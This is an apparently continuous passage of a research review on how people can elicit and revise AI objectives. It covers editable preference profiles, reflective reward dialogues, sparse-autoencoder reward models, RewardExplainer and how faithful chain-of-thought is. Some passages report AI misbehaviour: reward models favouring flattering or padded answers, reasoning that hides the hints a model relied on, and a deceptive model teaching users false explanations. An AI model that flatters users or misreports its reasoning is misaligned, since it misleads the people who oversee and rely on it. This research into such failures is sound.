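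The value of the edits depended heavily on the settings. With the live settings, the only edits that produced a gain clearly above zero were keeping or removing inferences about dilemmas. A company applying the method to a new kind of choice would first have to find good settings, and the researchers suggest a pilot with about 50 people.

It is also unclear which way of editing works better, since removing inferences did best on dilemmas and moving them did best on films. With removal, someone who loves action films and sees "You aren't into action intensity" can only delete the inference, which counts as indifference to action. That might explain removal's poor result on films, but the same limitation applied to dilemmas, where removal did well.

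### Profiles that people preferred

After their 20 choices, the people who had made edits compared two profiles of themselves, each ranking the dimensions from most to least valued. Only one profile took account of the edits, and they weren't told which. On a six-point scale from strongly preferring one profile to strongly preferring the other, they favoured the edited profile by an average of 0.47 to 0.64 points for dilemmas and 1.07 to 1.37 points for films. They also rated its predictions as more accurate.

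The website created these profiles with the live settings. With those settings, the edits improved accuracy on films by at most half a point. People therefore endorsed the edited profiles most strongly where the edits had least improved predictions of their choices.

They may have had good reason to, because twenty choices are a small and noisy sample, and someone who says they love historical films could be right even if the few they saw looked dull. But an edited profile also repeats what people have just told the system in response to as many as 60 inferences, so they would naturally find it familiar. The Swedish voters described earlier even endorsed a profile that researchers had invented. A more demanding test would be to ask people to compare the profiles again a month later, when they had forgotten most of their edits.

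### Corrections and revisions get the same score

These experiments score an edit by whether it helps predict the person's choices, which is a fair test of a correction. Wojtowicz and colleagues also simulated participants who had fixed preferences and gave mostly accurate feedback. Edits raised accuracy by 3.7 or 5.7 points on dilemmas and by 1.2 points on films. Since the simulated preferences never changed, corrections alone can produce gains at least as large as those in the experiments with people.

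Even a sincere revision can fail the same test. Suppose that after ten dilemmas a participant decides that privacy matters less than they had assumed, and edits the inferences accordingly. The new weights might predict two more of the last ten choices correctly and two fewer of the first ten. The average gain would be zero, although the model now predicts the participant's later choices better. Scoring only those choices would reveal the improvement. A session of 10 or 15 minutes leaves little time for such changes, but a rental website might collect choices for months.

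The choice of μ has the same weakness, with more serious consequences. The researchers searched for the value that best predicted held-out choices. This search will give the edits a large weight when users mostly correct the model, because those edits agree with their behaviour. But if users mostly revise their objectives, the edits conflict with their earlier choices, and the search will lower μ until the edits hardly count. A company that tuned its system this way would end up ignoring the users who were trying to break a habit.

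Accuracy could also improve because the model's inferences influence people's choices. Someone who has just agreed that they value tradition may pick the traditional action in the next dilemma to be consistent. The researchers could look for this by checking whether an unedited model predicts people's choices better when they have been reading its inferences.

An interface could separate the two kinds of edit by asking, "Did we get this wrong, or do you want to change it?" Depending on the answer, the system could then reinterpret the old choices or discount them. People won't always know, but even a rough answer would give the system more information than a deleted inference does.

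### Talking through what "respectful" means

Another way to collect revisions is through conversation. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system that helps people work out what they mean by a value and then judges an AI agent's behaviour on their behalf. They tested it with 21 people, who watched a computer-controlled character move around a small grid of orchards. Each of four characters owned an orchard, and the participants judged whether the main character behaved respectfully.

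The system picks a varied set of the character's routes, and the person explains whether each one is respectful. A language model then generates a hypothesis about which features the person is relying on and lists others they could consider. For example, the hypothesis might be that they care about trespassing, and the list might include picking up litter. If this changes the person's mind, they can explain the routes again.

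Next, the system identifies routes it can't classify confidently. It calculates its uncertainty as 1 − |p − q|, where p and q are the probabilities that the language model gives to "respectful" and "disrespectful". Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.90, whereas 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.02. The person explains the route with the highest uncertainty. The language model then acts as a personal reward model and uses the whole conversation to classify new routes.

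Each participant then labelled 50 routes, and the researchers used 20 of them as the test. The system's balanced accuracy was 68%, compared with 59% for a similar language model that had the person's explanations but not the reflective dialogue. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on respectful routes and on disrespectful ones, so a system that always gave the same answer would score 50%. A second experiment asked nine people what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid an accident. Accuracy was 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it, though with so few people the true gain could plausibly be from 4 to 27 points.

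The dialogue might have produced these gains by helping people communicate a definition they already had, or by changing their definition.

*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), a longer account of the same experiments, explains that the comparison model used only what people had said before they reflected, while the test used labels they gave afterwards. If someone's idea of respect had changed by then, the comparison model was predicting from a definition the person no longer held. It would have done worse even if the dialogue had conveyed nothing but that change.

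Participants' definitions did change. In interviews, several said they had begun with simple ideas, such as staying in one's own orchard, and developed them after seeing examples or the system's suggestions. Seven of the 21 participants went back to explain the routes again. In the driving experiment only one of nine participants did, yet the dialogue still helped, so better communication probably accounts for some of the gain. One of the nine mentioned another cause, saying they noticed new factors "as more cases came up".

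The dialogue took about 16 minutes on average in the orchard experiment and 18 in the driving experiment. Blair and colleagues also trained a small neural network for each person on 30 of their labels, which would have taken seven or eight minutes to produce at the participants' average pace. These networks reached 59% for respectful behaviour, well below the dialogue, and 79% for driving, well above it. They had the advantage of learning from the same kind of labels they had to predict, and the driving networks also received a ready-made list of relevant facts about each accident. Networks given pictures of the accidents instead of this list scored 67%.

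People also agreed more about driving than about respect. A single network trained on everyone's labels scored 77% for driving but 48% for respect, which is no better than guessing. The participants used 12 different features to judge respect, and only two people used the same set. A long conversation seems most worthwhile for values like respect, where other people's answers are little help.

### Telling people what a robot has not learned

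A version of the flat-hunter's problem arises when robots learn from demonstrations. Someone showing a robot arm how to carry coffee may pass close to a laptop because they don't mind, or because they are concentrating on keeping the mug upright. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, which suggests that the person wasn't controlling them. The robot then names such a feature and asks for more demonstrations.

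Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. When the robot named the neglected feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward slightly, by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it gave no guidance or showed its current best path, the reward got slightly worse. People who only watched the path often misidentified what the robot was missing. The improvement depended on the program assuming that people had attended to the named feature. Without that assumption, the reward got worse even after people received the explanation. The explanation therefore helped largely because the program could use it to interpret the new demonstrations.

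In October 2026, the same researchers asked people for choices instead of extra demonstrations. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) showed 12 people pairs of simulated paths for the mug and asked which they preferred. Before some sets of questions, the program said it was uncertain about a feature, such as the distance to the laptop, and asked people to focus on it.

The program used the Bradley–Terry formula, but when it had asked people to focus on the laptop, it counted only the difference in the paths' distances to the laptop. In some conditions it also began with a prior that kept what the demonstrations had shown about the other features and discarded what they seemed to show about the laptop. This stopped it from concluding that people didn't care about the laptop when they had only neglected it in their demonstrations.

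After ten questions, the new prior and the explanations had each improved the learned reward by about the same amount, and using both worked best. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, lowering the average workload score (out of 100) from 24.7 to 17.6 without the new prior and from 25.1 to 17.2 with it. But participants didn't clearly prefer having explanations.

This experiment tests whether people can communicate an objective, not whether they can discover what they want. The researchers told participants the four objectives: keep the mug upright, keep it near the table, stay away from the laptop, and stay away from the person. They also showed them three paths chosen using the true reward. A participant who didn't care about the laptop was supposed to answer as if they did. The explanations also always named the right feature, which a robot working from real demonstrations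 couldn't guarantee.

Focusing on one feature also has a drawback. In simulations where the demonstrations had neglected a single feature, the explanations helped at first, but the learned reward got worse as the questions continued. Answers about the laptop alone don't show how to weigh it against a spill. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another said they liked balancing the features themselves. The flat-hunter's choice depends on this balance. If the website asked them to ignore the rent and think only about the commute, it would learn that they prefer shorter journeys but not how much extra rent they would pay for one.

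### What counted as a better objective

Two older studies used other tests. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), 36 people compared imaginary mushrooms using a scoring rule the researchers gave them. Some also said which features had mattered, and the program treated any feature they left out as irrelevant. It could then swap those features between the two mushrooms to create new training examples with the same answer. If someone named two of the six features, one choice could produce up to 15 extra examples. This helped the program learn the rule from fewer choices, but it relies on people remembering everything that matters. In an earlier study, people who specified tasks for a robot often forgot something.

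*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) let people use their own objectives. Ten drivers answered 20 questions in which they only compared two ways of driving and 20 in which they also answered about the features of each. The program learned one reward from each set. Because the researchers couldn't observe the drivers' true reward, they found the best driving path under each learned reward and asked the drivers which they preferred.

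| Study | Who set the objective | How the researchers tested what the system learned |
|---|---|---|
| Wojtowicz and colleagues | The participant | Whether it predicted the participant's choices |
| Blair and colleagues | The participant | Whether it predicted labels the participant gave after the dialogue |
| Merker and colleagues, October | The researchers | How well its preferred paths scored on the true reward |
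| *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* | The researchers | Whether it identified the best options under the true reward |
| *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* | The participant | Whether the participant preferred the resulting behaviour |

Comparing against a true reward gives the clearest answer, but only for people who are passing on an objective somebody else gave them. Predicting people's own choices or labels lets them have their own objectives, but it treats those choices or labels as correct. Asking people to compare the resulting behaviour comes closest to testing a training target, because they see what the system would do with that target. They can still misjudge the behaviour in the ways discussed in the previous section, such as by preferring a path they later regret.

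The difference matters more once a company trains an AI system on the result. Training pushes a system towards whatever scores highest, including answers unlike any that people compared. If the flat-hunter's edited weight for light were slightly too high, the website would misrank a few ordinary flats, but an AI that designed flats to score well on the same model might produce one with glass walls, an hour and a half from the office. Neither Wojtowicz and colleagues nor Blair and colleagues trained an agent on what their systems had learned, so their results don't show how well edited objectives work in training.

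### When edits are worth the time

Edits help most when the system has seen few choices. In the experiments on dilemmas and films, models that used edits were much more accurate at first than models that didn't, but the gap closed as the number of choices approached 20. A website that already has hundreds of someone's choices would probably gain little accuracy by asking about each new one, unless certain features always occur together, as when every bright flat is also near the office.

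Edits also take time that people could spend making more choices. People who edited had to consider three inferences after each of their 20 choices. The median session, including practice and the final ratings, lasted just over 14 minutes for dilemmas and just under 10 for films, but those times cover all three groups, so they don't show how long the edits took. Wojtowicz and colleagues compared models that had the same number of choices, without matching the time people spent. If editing doubled the time per choice, a fair comparison would be 20 choices with edits against 40 without. EluciDebug's users faced a similar trade-off, and those who had only sorted messages got better results once the classifier could use every word.

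The form of the question also affects how demanding it is to answer. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, people who compared the mushrooms on every feature took longer and were more frustrated than people who only chose between them. People who chose and also described the important features in words showed no clear increase in time or frustration, but with 12 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate increase. A system that asks "What mattered most here?" after an occasional choice might get much of the benefit without 60 separate inferences.

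For chatbots, the possible benefit looks large in theory. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can pick the answer that suits a particular user. The best ones get 70% to 75% right without any information about the user, and a model given the user's written criteria gets about 98% to 99%. But those criteria also determine which answer counts as right, so the higher figure shows how much a perfect statement of the user's wishes would help, rather than one that people would actually write. With the real ratings that Chen and colleagues analysed, what people had written about other conversations hardly improved the predictions.

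A company could test where its own users fall between those results. Some users would spend a few minutes editing a model of their preferences, while others would spend the same time comparing more answers. The company would then train a version of the assistant for each user. Some weeks later, each user would choose between answers from their own version and a standard one, without knowing which was which. If the users who had edited chose their own version more often than the others did, editing would have been a better use of the time than comparing answers, whether the edits were corrections or changes of mind.

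## Can the reasoning of large models be shown well enough?

Most people in the studies so far edited models simple enough to display. EluciDebug counted words, the food charity's models added up weighted factors, and each profile of someone's taste in films had ten entries. The large neural network that scores a chatbot's answers has no slider for honesty or length. Researchers have to find something in it that people can read before people can learn anything about their objective from it.

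### Turning activations into features

While a network processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A single number rarely stands for one idea. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network represents each idea as a pattern across the whole list, called a direction, and adds these patterns together. This would let it represent more ideas than there are numbers in the list.

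A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network meant to separate the patterns again. Its encoder converts the activations into a much longer list of feature strengths and sets almost all of them to zero. Its decoder multiplies each remaining strength by that feature's direction and adds the results. Training adjusts both parts until the sum is close to the original activations. Because only a few features may be active at once, the autoencoder reconstructs the activations best when each direction accounts for a large part of them on its own.

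Suppose the activations are two numbers, 1.2 and 1.6, and the autoencoder has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), of which it may use only one at a time. The encoder multiplies the activations by each direction, gets strengths of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, and keeps the largest. The decoder then multiplies (0.6, 0.8) by 2.0, which gives back exactly 1.2 and 1.6. If that feature is active when a text contains an apology and at no other time, a person can reasonably call it "apology".

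This training doesn't require the features to make sense to people. Researchers have to name them afterwards, and because there are often tens of thousands, they usually have a language model read texts that activate each feature and describe what those texts have in common.

### A reward made of named features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM whose score comes directly from such features. They trained an autoencoder on activations from halfway through a Llama 3 language model, discarded the layers above that point, and connected the features to the reward:

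reward = sum over all features of (strength of the feature × its weight)

The larger version of SARM has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active for any one answer. Zhang and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula to fit the weights to about 80,000 comparisons between answers. SARM's score is a weighted sum, like a flat's utility, but nobody picked its features the way the rental website's designers picked rent and commute.

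The readable design did not reduce accuracy. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models prefer the better answers, SARM scored 73.6, higher than every other model in the comparison, including GPT-4.1 at 72.3. When the researchers replaced the trained encoder with a random one of the same size, the score fell to 68.4.

In principle, people could edit SARM the way the flat-hunter edits the website. Suppose two answers have equal rewards, and a feature has a strength of 3 in the first and 0 in the second. Raising the feature's weight by 0.5 adds 1.5 to the first answer's reward and nothing to the second's, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the first rises from 50% to 82%. Zhang and colleagues made an edit of this kind by multiplying the weight of a safety-related feature. Rewards rose for safe answers to dangerous questions and hardly moved for all other answers taken together.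 That second group mixed unsafe answers to the same questions with answers on every other topic, so a rise among the unsafe answers alone might not have shown up.

Editing works only if the features are named correctly, and some of SARM's names look doubtful. GPT-4o named one positively weighted feature "ethical considerations". It activates on a suggestion to discuss equality and respect, but also on a stock closing line inviting the user to ask further questions. A feature named "derogatory and offensive" activates on a mild joke about an American, a Brit and a German in a bar, and on advice about living frugally under an alias. Someone who sees a positive weight on "ethical considerations" will probably approve of it, but they may actually be approving a reward for polite endings.

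### What annotators' choices reward

Developers can also examine the comparisons the network learns from instead of the network itself. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to describe seven public sets of comparisons. They converted each answer into an embedding and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. An autoencoder then broke these differences into 32 features for each dataset, with about four active in a typical pair.

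A language model looked at five pairs in which a feature was strong and described the difference between the answers, for example "uses emojis". To check the description, another language model used it to judge which answer in each of 300 new pairs had more of the quality. The researchers kept a feature only if these judgments correlated with the feature's strength. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, controlling for length.

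This separates what a dataset can measure from what people preferred. If both answers in every pair are equally religious, the choices can't reveal any preference about religion, however strongly the annotators feel. The table lists some of the preferences found. LMArena is a public website where people vote on chatbots' answers, HH-RLHF is an early dataset from Anthropic, and Community Alignment uses answers that a model wrote to reflect diverse values.

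| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
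| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

Some of these would be useful for revising an objective. PRISM's annotators disliked both answers that avoided a controversy and answers that took a side. Someone who had told a company only that its chatbot should "be neutral" might realize from this that they wanted it to discuss controversies and present several views.

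Other results are easy to misread. Movva and colleagues read the examples behind the penalty for sustainability and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the question. The annotators may still have cared about the environment, since 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. An annotator could accept the measured penalty and still say that it didn't describe their values. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a similar problem in HH-RLHF, where features such as formal legal language and quotations seemed to affect the choices. Annotators often had to choose between a harmful answer and an unhelpful one. They consistently chose the unhelpful one, so they also seemed to prefer whatever else it contained.

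The descriptions capture much of what drove the choices. With only these features, a model achieved about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. In one dataset where annotators wrote down their reasons, 60% of the reasons matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. But the remaining third of the reward model's improvement has no description, and a reward model trained on the same comparisons could rely on something that isn't in the list.

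### Who revises a pooled objective

The 31-point penalty for refusals on LMArena came mostly from pairs in which one answer refused a toxic request and the other complied. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a small reward model on the resulting data. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), and its accuracy on other topics hardly changed.

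The description of the LMArena users' choices was accurate, but the researchers rejected those choices without asking the users whether they regretted their votes. They used the method to find out what to change, and didn't show the users what it had revealed about them. Although a company has good reasons to reject a preference for dangerous answers, the new reward model then reflects the company's objective, which the users may not share.

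A company's staff could still use it to revise their own objective, much as the university's faculty could learn from past admissions. Staff who had agreed that their chatbot should be "helpful" would find that the people supplying the data counted most refusals as unhelpful, and would have to decide which refusals to keep. They would also have to choose between datasets. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF, so a company that mixes the three trains its model on a compromise that none of the groups expressed.

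Movva and colleagues estimated how much individuals in the Community Alignment data differed on each feature. People differed most on writing in paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. Most disliked paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred them. Fitting only the weight for this feature to each person, using up to 16 of their conversations, improved predictions of their other choices by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but it shows that a few conversations are enough to learn something about a person when the model has only one weight to fit.

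The researchers personalised formatting but left out political features to avoid creating echo chambers. A product built this way would let users revise their formatting preferences, such as bullet points, while its developers decided everything else. That may be prudent or paternalistic, depending on the feature, and users can object only if they can see which weights the developers control.

### Testing a reason by editing the answer

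*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains existing reward models without changing their design. A language model compares a higher-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one and proposes qualities that could explain the difference. To test each quality, another language model adds it to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, trying to leave everything else unchanged. If the explanation is right, adding the quality should raise the reward model's score and removing it should lower the score.

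In one example, the prompt is "Why can cattle fly?" and the proposed reason is that the better answer replies directly before giving any background. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the beginning of the worse answer raised its reward from 0.3 to 3.0. Moving the direct reply to the end of the better answer lowered its reward from 7.1 to 5.8. The second change is more convincing evidence, because the worse answer had mentioned cattle having wings. The added sentence therefore also corrected a mistake, and the reward model may have responded to that.

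He and colleagues used reasons that passed in both directions as training examples of good explanations, and plausible reasons that failed as examples of bad ones. The table shows how three reasons for each of 300 new pairs performed across three reward models.

| Who proposed the reasons | Passed both edits | Picked out the answer with the higher reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 19–23% | 72–74% |
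| GPT-4o | 35–38% | 75–79% |
| RewardExplainer before training on edits | 25–40% | 61–80% |
| RewardExplainer after training on edits | 38–48% | 82–92% |

Training on the edits clearly helped, but more than half of the reasons still failed at least one edit. Clumsy rewrites may have caused some of the failures. Some passes may be luck, since a reason passes if the score moves in the right direction. If irrelevant edits raised and lowered scores equally often, a quarter of the reasons tested with them would pass both tests.

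The last column shows that an explanation can fit the rewards well without identifying what caused them. A judge given only the reason could usually tell which answer had the higher reward, but changing the quality named in the reason often failed to change the reward as predicted. Better answers tend to be clearer, longer and more polite all at once, so any one of these qualities can predict which answer has the higher reward even if it didn't affect the reward.

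He and colleagues also looked for reasons that had little to do with the quality of an answer. From 50 pairs they identified six suspect habits, including padding, polished language, repeating the user's situation back to them, and adding precise-looking uncertainty. They wrote these habits into worse answers and trained the reward models to keep rejecting those answers. Scores on a test of resistance to such tricks rose by 7.6, 8.5 and 1.0 points. Training on the same amount of ordinary comparison data raised them by only 4.6, 6.0 and 0.6.

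Language models judged all of this, and no users took part. Yet users might want to decide for themselves whether some of the suspect habits are faults. One of the broader preferences the method found was for friendly, validating language, which He and colleagues suspected of encouraging flattery. A lonely user and a busy engineer could reasonably disagree about whether that preference is a fault in the reward model or an accurate reflection of what they want.

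### Names that don't match their features

SARM's weights are faithful in the same sense as the rental website's $150, because the model uses them to compute the reward. The names are much less certain, and a person reading the display depends on them.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) gives an example of a feature whose name correctly described when it was active but not what it did. The feature was named "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active in sentences such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but...". If the name had also described the feature's effect, turning it down should have produced fewer disclaimers and changed little else. The results didn't fit that prediction, and when the researchers turned the feature up and asked the model whether it was sentient, the model described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection".

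The features may also be the wrong ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and checked how many of them each of four types of autoencoder found. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three found only 7% to 9% of the true features. TopK, the type SARM uses, found 43%. All four mostly found the common features and missed the rare ones. This is a serious limitation for elicitation, because a person may care a great deal about something that seldom comes up.

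Korznikov and colleagues then ran tests on real language models, where nobody knows the true features. They compared normal autoencoders with versions in which some parts were random and could learn little or nothing. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for how easy their features were to interpret, and the normal ones scored 0.90. For making targeted changes to a model, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72. A feature's sensible name and good score may therefore depend less on what the autoencoder has learned than they seem to.

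Some uses of the method are less exposed to this criticism. Movva and colleagues used only 32 features for each dataset and discarded those whose descriptions failed on new pairs, and SARM's accuracy did fall when its encoder was random. But these checks support different claims. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, distinguishes four questions: whether the autoencoder has found the real features, whether a description predicts when a feature is active, whether the model uses the feature in its computation, and whether the feature is useful for a task. Evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. Even a successful edit can mislead, because it may change the model's answer through a route the model doesn't normally use.

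Sentences written by a model don't avoid the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool describes activations in English, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) announced it as "turning Claude's thoughts into text". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that another model can rebuild the activations from a description that doesn't explain them. A postman can find "the flat above the bakery" from those words without learning what it is like to live there. Similarly, a description could be specific enough to pick out an internal state while being wrong about its role. For Claude Opus 4.6 and two smaller Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals, but that figure does not measure whether the descriptions are true.

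Šekrst and Geld describe one of the independent checks that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran. When a description indicated that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit", the researchers changed the word to "mouse" and fed the difference back into the model, which then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This is evidence that the described state affects the rhyme. A user would need a check of this kind to have good grounds for trusting any particular sentence about their preferences.

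### Reasoning written before an answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a model that compares two answers can write down why it prefers one. Researchers often test such reasoning by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which summarises these experiments, reasoning models mentioned relying on the hint less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models are still considerably more faithful than models not trained to reason this way.

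*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) used a different test on 16 leading models, removing one step of the reasoning at a time and recording how often the answer changed. For general-purpose models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, the answer changed for fewer than 18% of steps, so most of the reasoning did not seem to contribute to the answer. For OpenAI's o4-mini, it changed for 74% to 88% of steps on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. This test can underestimate a step's importance if other steps contain the same information, but that is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

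The type of task also seems to matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research showing that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, and that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Choosing the more pleasant of two replies probably takes less reasoning than solving a mathematics problem. If so, a model's written reasons for a preference are among the least trustworthy, though they may also be the easiest to read.

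*Position* (2026), an argument for making language models more consistent, suggests checking a model's reasons against its behaviour on altered questions, and training it so that the two agree. If a model recommends a flat because of the light, it should change its recommendation when the flat becomes dark and nothing else changes. The flat-hunter could run this check without access to the model's internals. He et al. did much the same with reward models.

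### Does a wrong explanation still help?

An unfaithful explanation can still make someone think. A company's staff might read that annotators dislike sustainability, discover that this is misleading, and in the process write a good rule about when a chatbot should bring up the environment. People also learn what they want from things that don't describe a reward model at all, such as novels and arguments with friends.

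But revising an objective this way doesn't reliably tell a person what the model will do. Suppose a user is tired of being lectured, sees that SARM rewards "ethical considerations", and lowers the weight to zero. If that feature mostly detects polite closing lines, the model will stop rewarding those and keep rewarding lectures. The user may understand their own wishes perfectly and still produce a bad training target. They may not notice, because the display now shows what they asked for.

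Faithfulness therefore matters most when the person edits the model through the explanation. If they only use the explanation to think, and then write their objective in their own words, its errors do less damage, because the developers can test the model against the written objective on new answers. Any mismatch will show up in the model's behaviour.

An unfaithful explanation can do harm before anyone edits anything, if people accept it as a description of themselves. But if a study showed that people reflected just as well with sham explanations as with real ones, developers would have little reason to use interpretability as an aid to reflection. They could ask people a few good questions instead.

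### A model that teaches its user

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the display with a conversation. In "agentic interpretability", a language model estimates what the user already understands and uses that estimate over several turns to help them understand the model. It might volunteer an explanation, point out a misunderstanding, or set a short quiz. Kim and colleagues compare the model to a good teacher, who succeeds only if the student learns.

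In one of their examples, a model might explain that it gives higher ratings to answers with flowery language, and the user would then try to predict how it would rate new answers. Correct predictions would show that the user had understood the explanation. This would be a useful first step for elicitation, because a user who can predict that the model will rate the flowery version higher can decide whether they want it to.

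One reason for this approach is practical. A list of 65,000 features is useless to most people, but a conversation can start with the two or three that affect the user's problem and explain them in familiar terms. Kim and colleagues also value the user's understanding for its own sake. They worry that people, especially those without technical training, will fall behind as models improve, and they think developers should make use of the time while models are still largely cooperative.

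Kim and colleagues accept that a deceptive model could mislead its student and that a conversation may leave out something important, so they recommend other methods for safety audits. They also suggest "open-model surgery," in which researchers question a model while changing its internal activity and compare its explanations with the observed effects. They answer the complaint that a conversation leaves nothing for others to check by pointing out that the model can write a summary at the end.

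A harder problem is that, as Kim and colleagues concede, models often lack accurate information about why they behave as they do. A model could spend an hour fluently and patiently teaching a user a wrong explanation of its behavior. The quiz would catch some of these mistakes, because a user who had learned a wrong explanation would predict badly, but it would miss others. RewardExplainer's results suggest that a false explanation can still predict which answer the model prefers.

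The quiz also measures what people have learned about the model, not about themselves. Someone could get every question right because they had come to share the model's preferences. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, ten minutes with a chatbot that recommended nothing shifted the values people reported, at least briefly. A chatbot that adapts each explanation to what it has inferred about the user would have more ways to persuade them. It would also be hard to compare versions of such a chatbot, because each user's replies change what it explains next.

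Kim and colleagues illustrate the proposal with hypothetical examples and report no study of users. None of the other work described here shows that people revised an objective after reading a large model's internals. SARM's researchers chose which weight to change themselves, and language models graded RewardExplainer. The participants who edited inferences in Wojtowicz and colleagues' method read about their own choices rather than a model's internals, in dimensions that a language model had suggested. Movva and colleagues came closest to involving readers by asking three outside machine learning researchers to assess 47 features that predicted people's choices. The researchers rated 41 as helpful, but the study did not test whether reading them changed anyone's mind about what a chatbot should be rewarded for.
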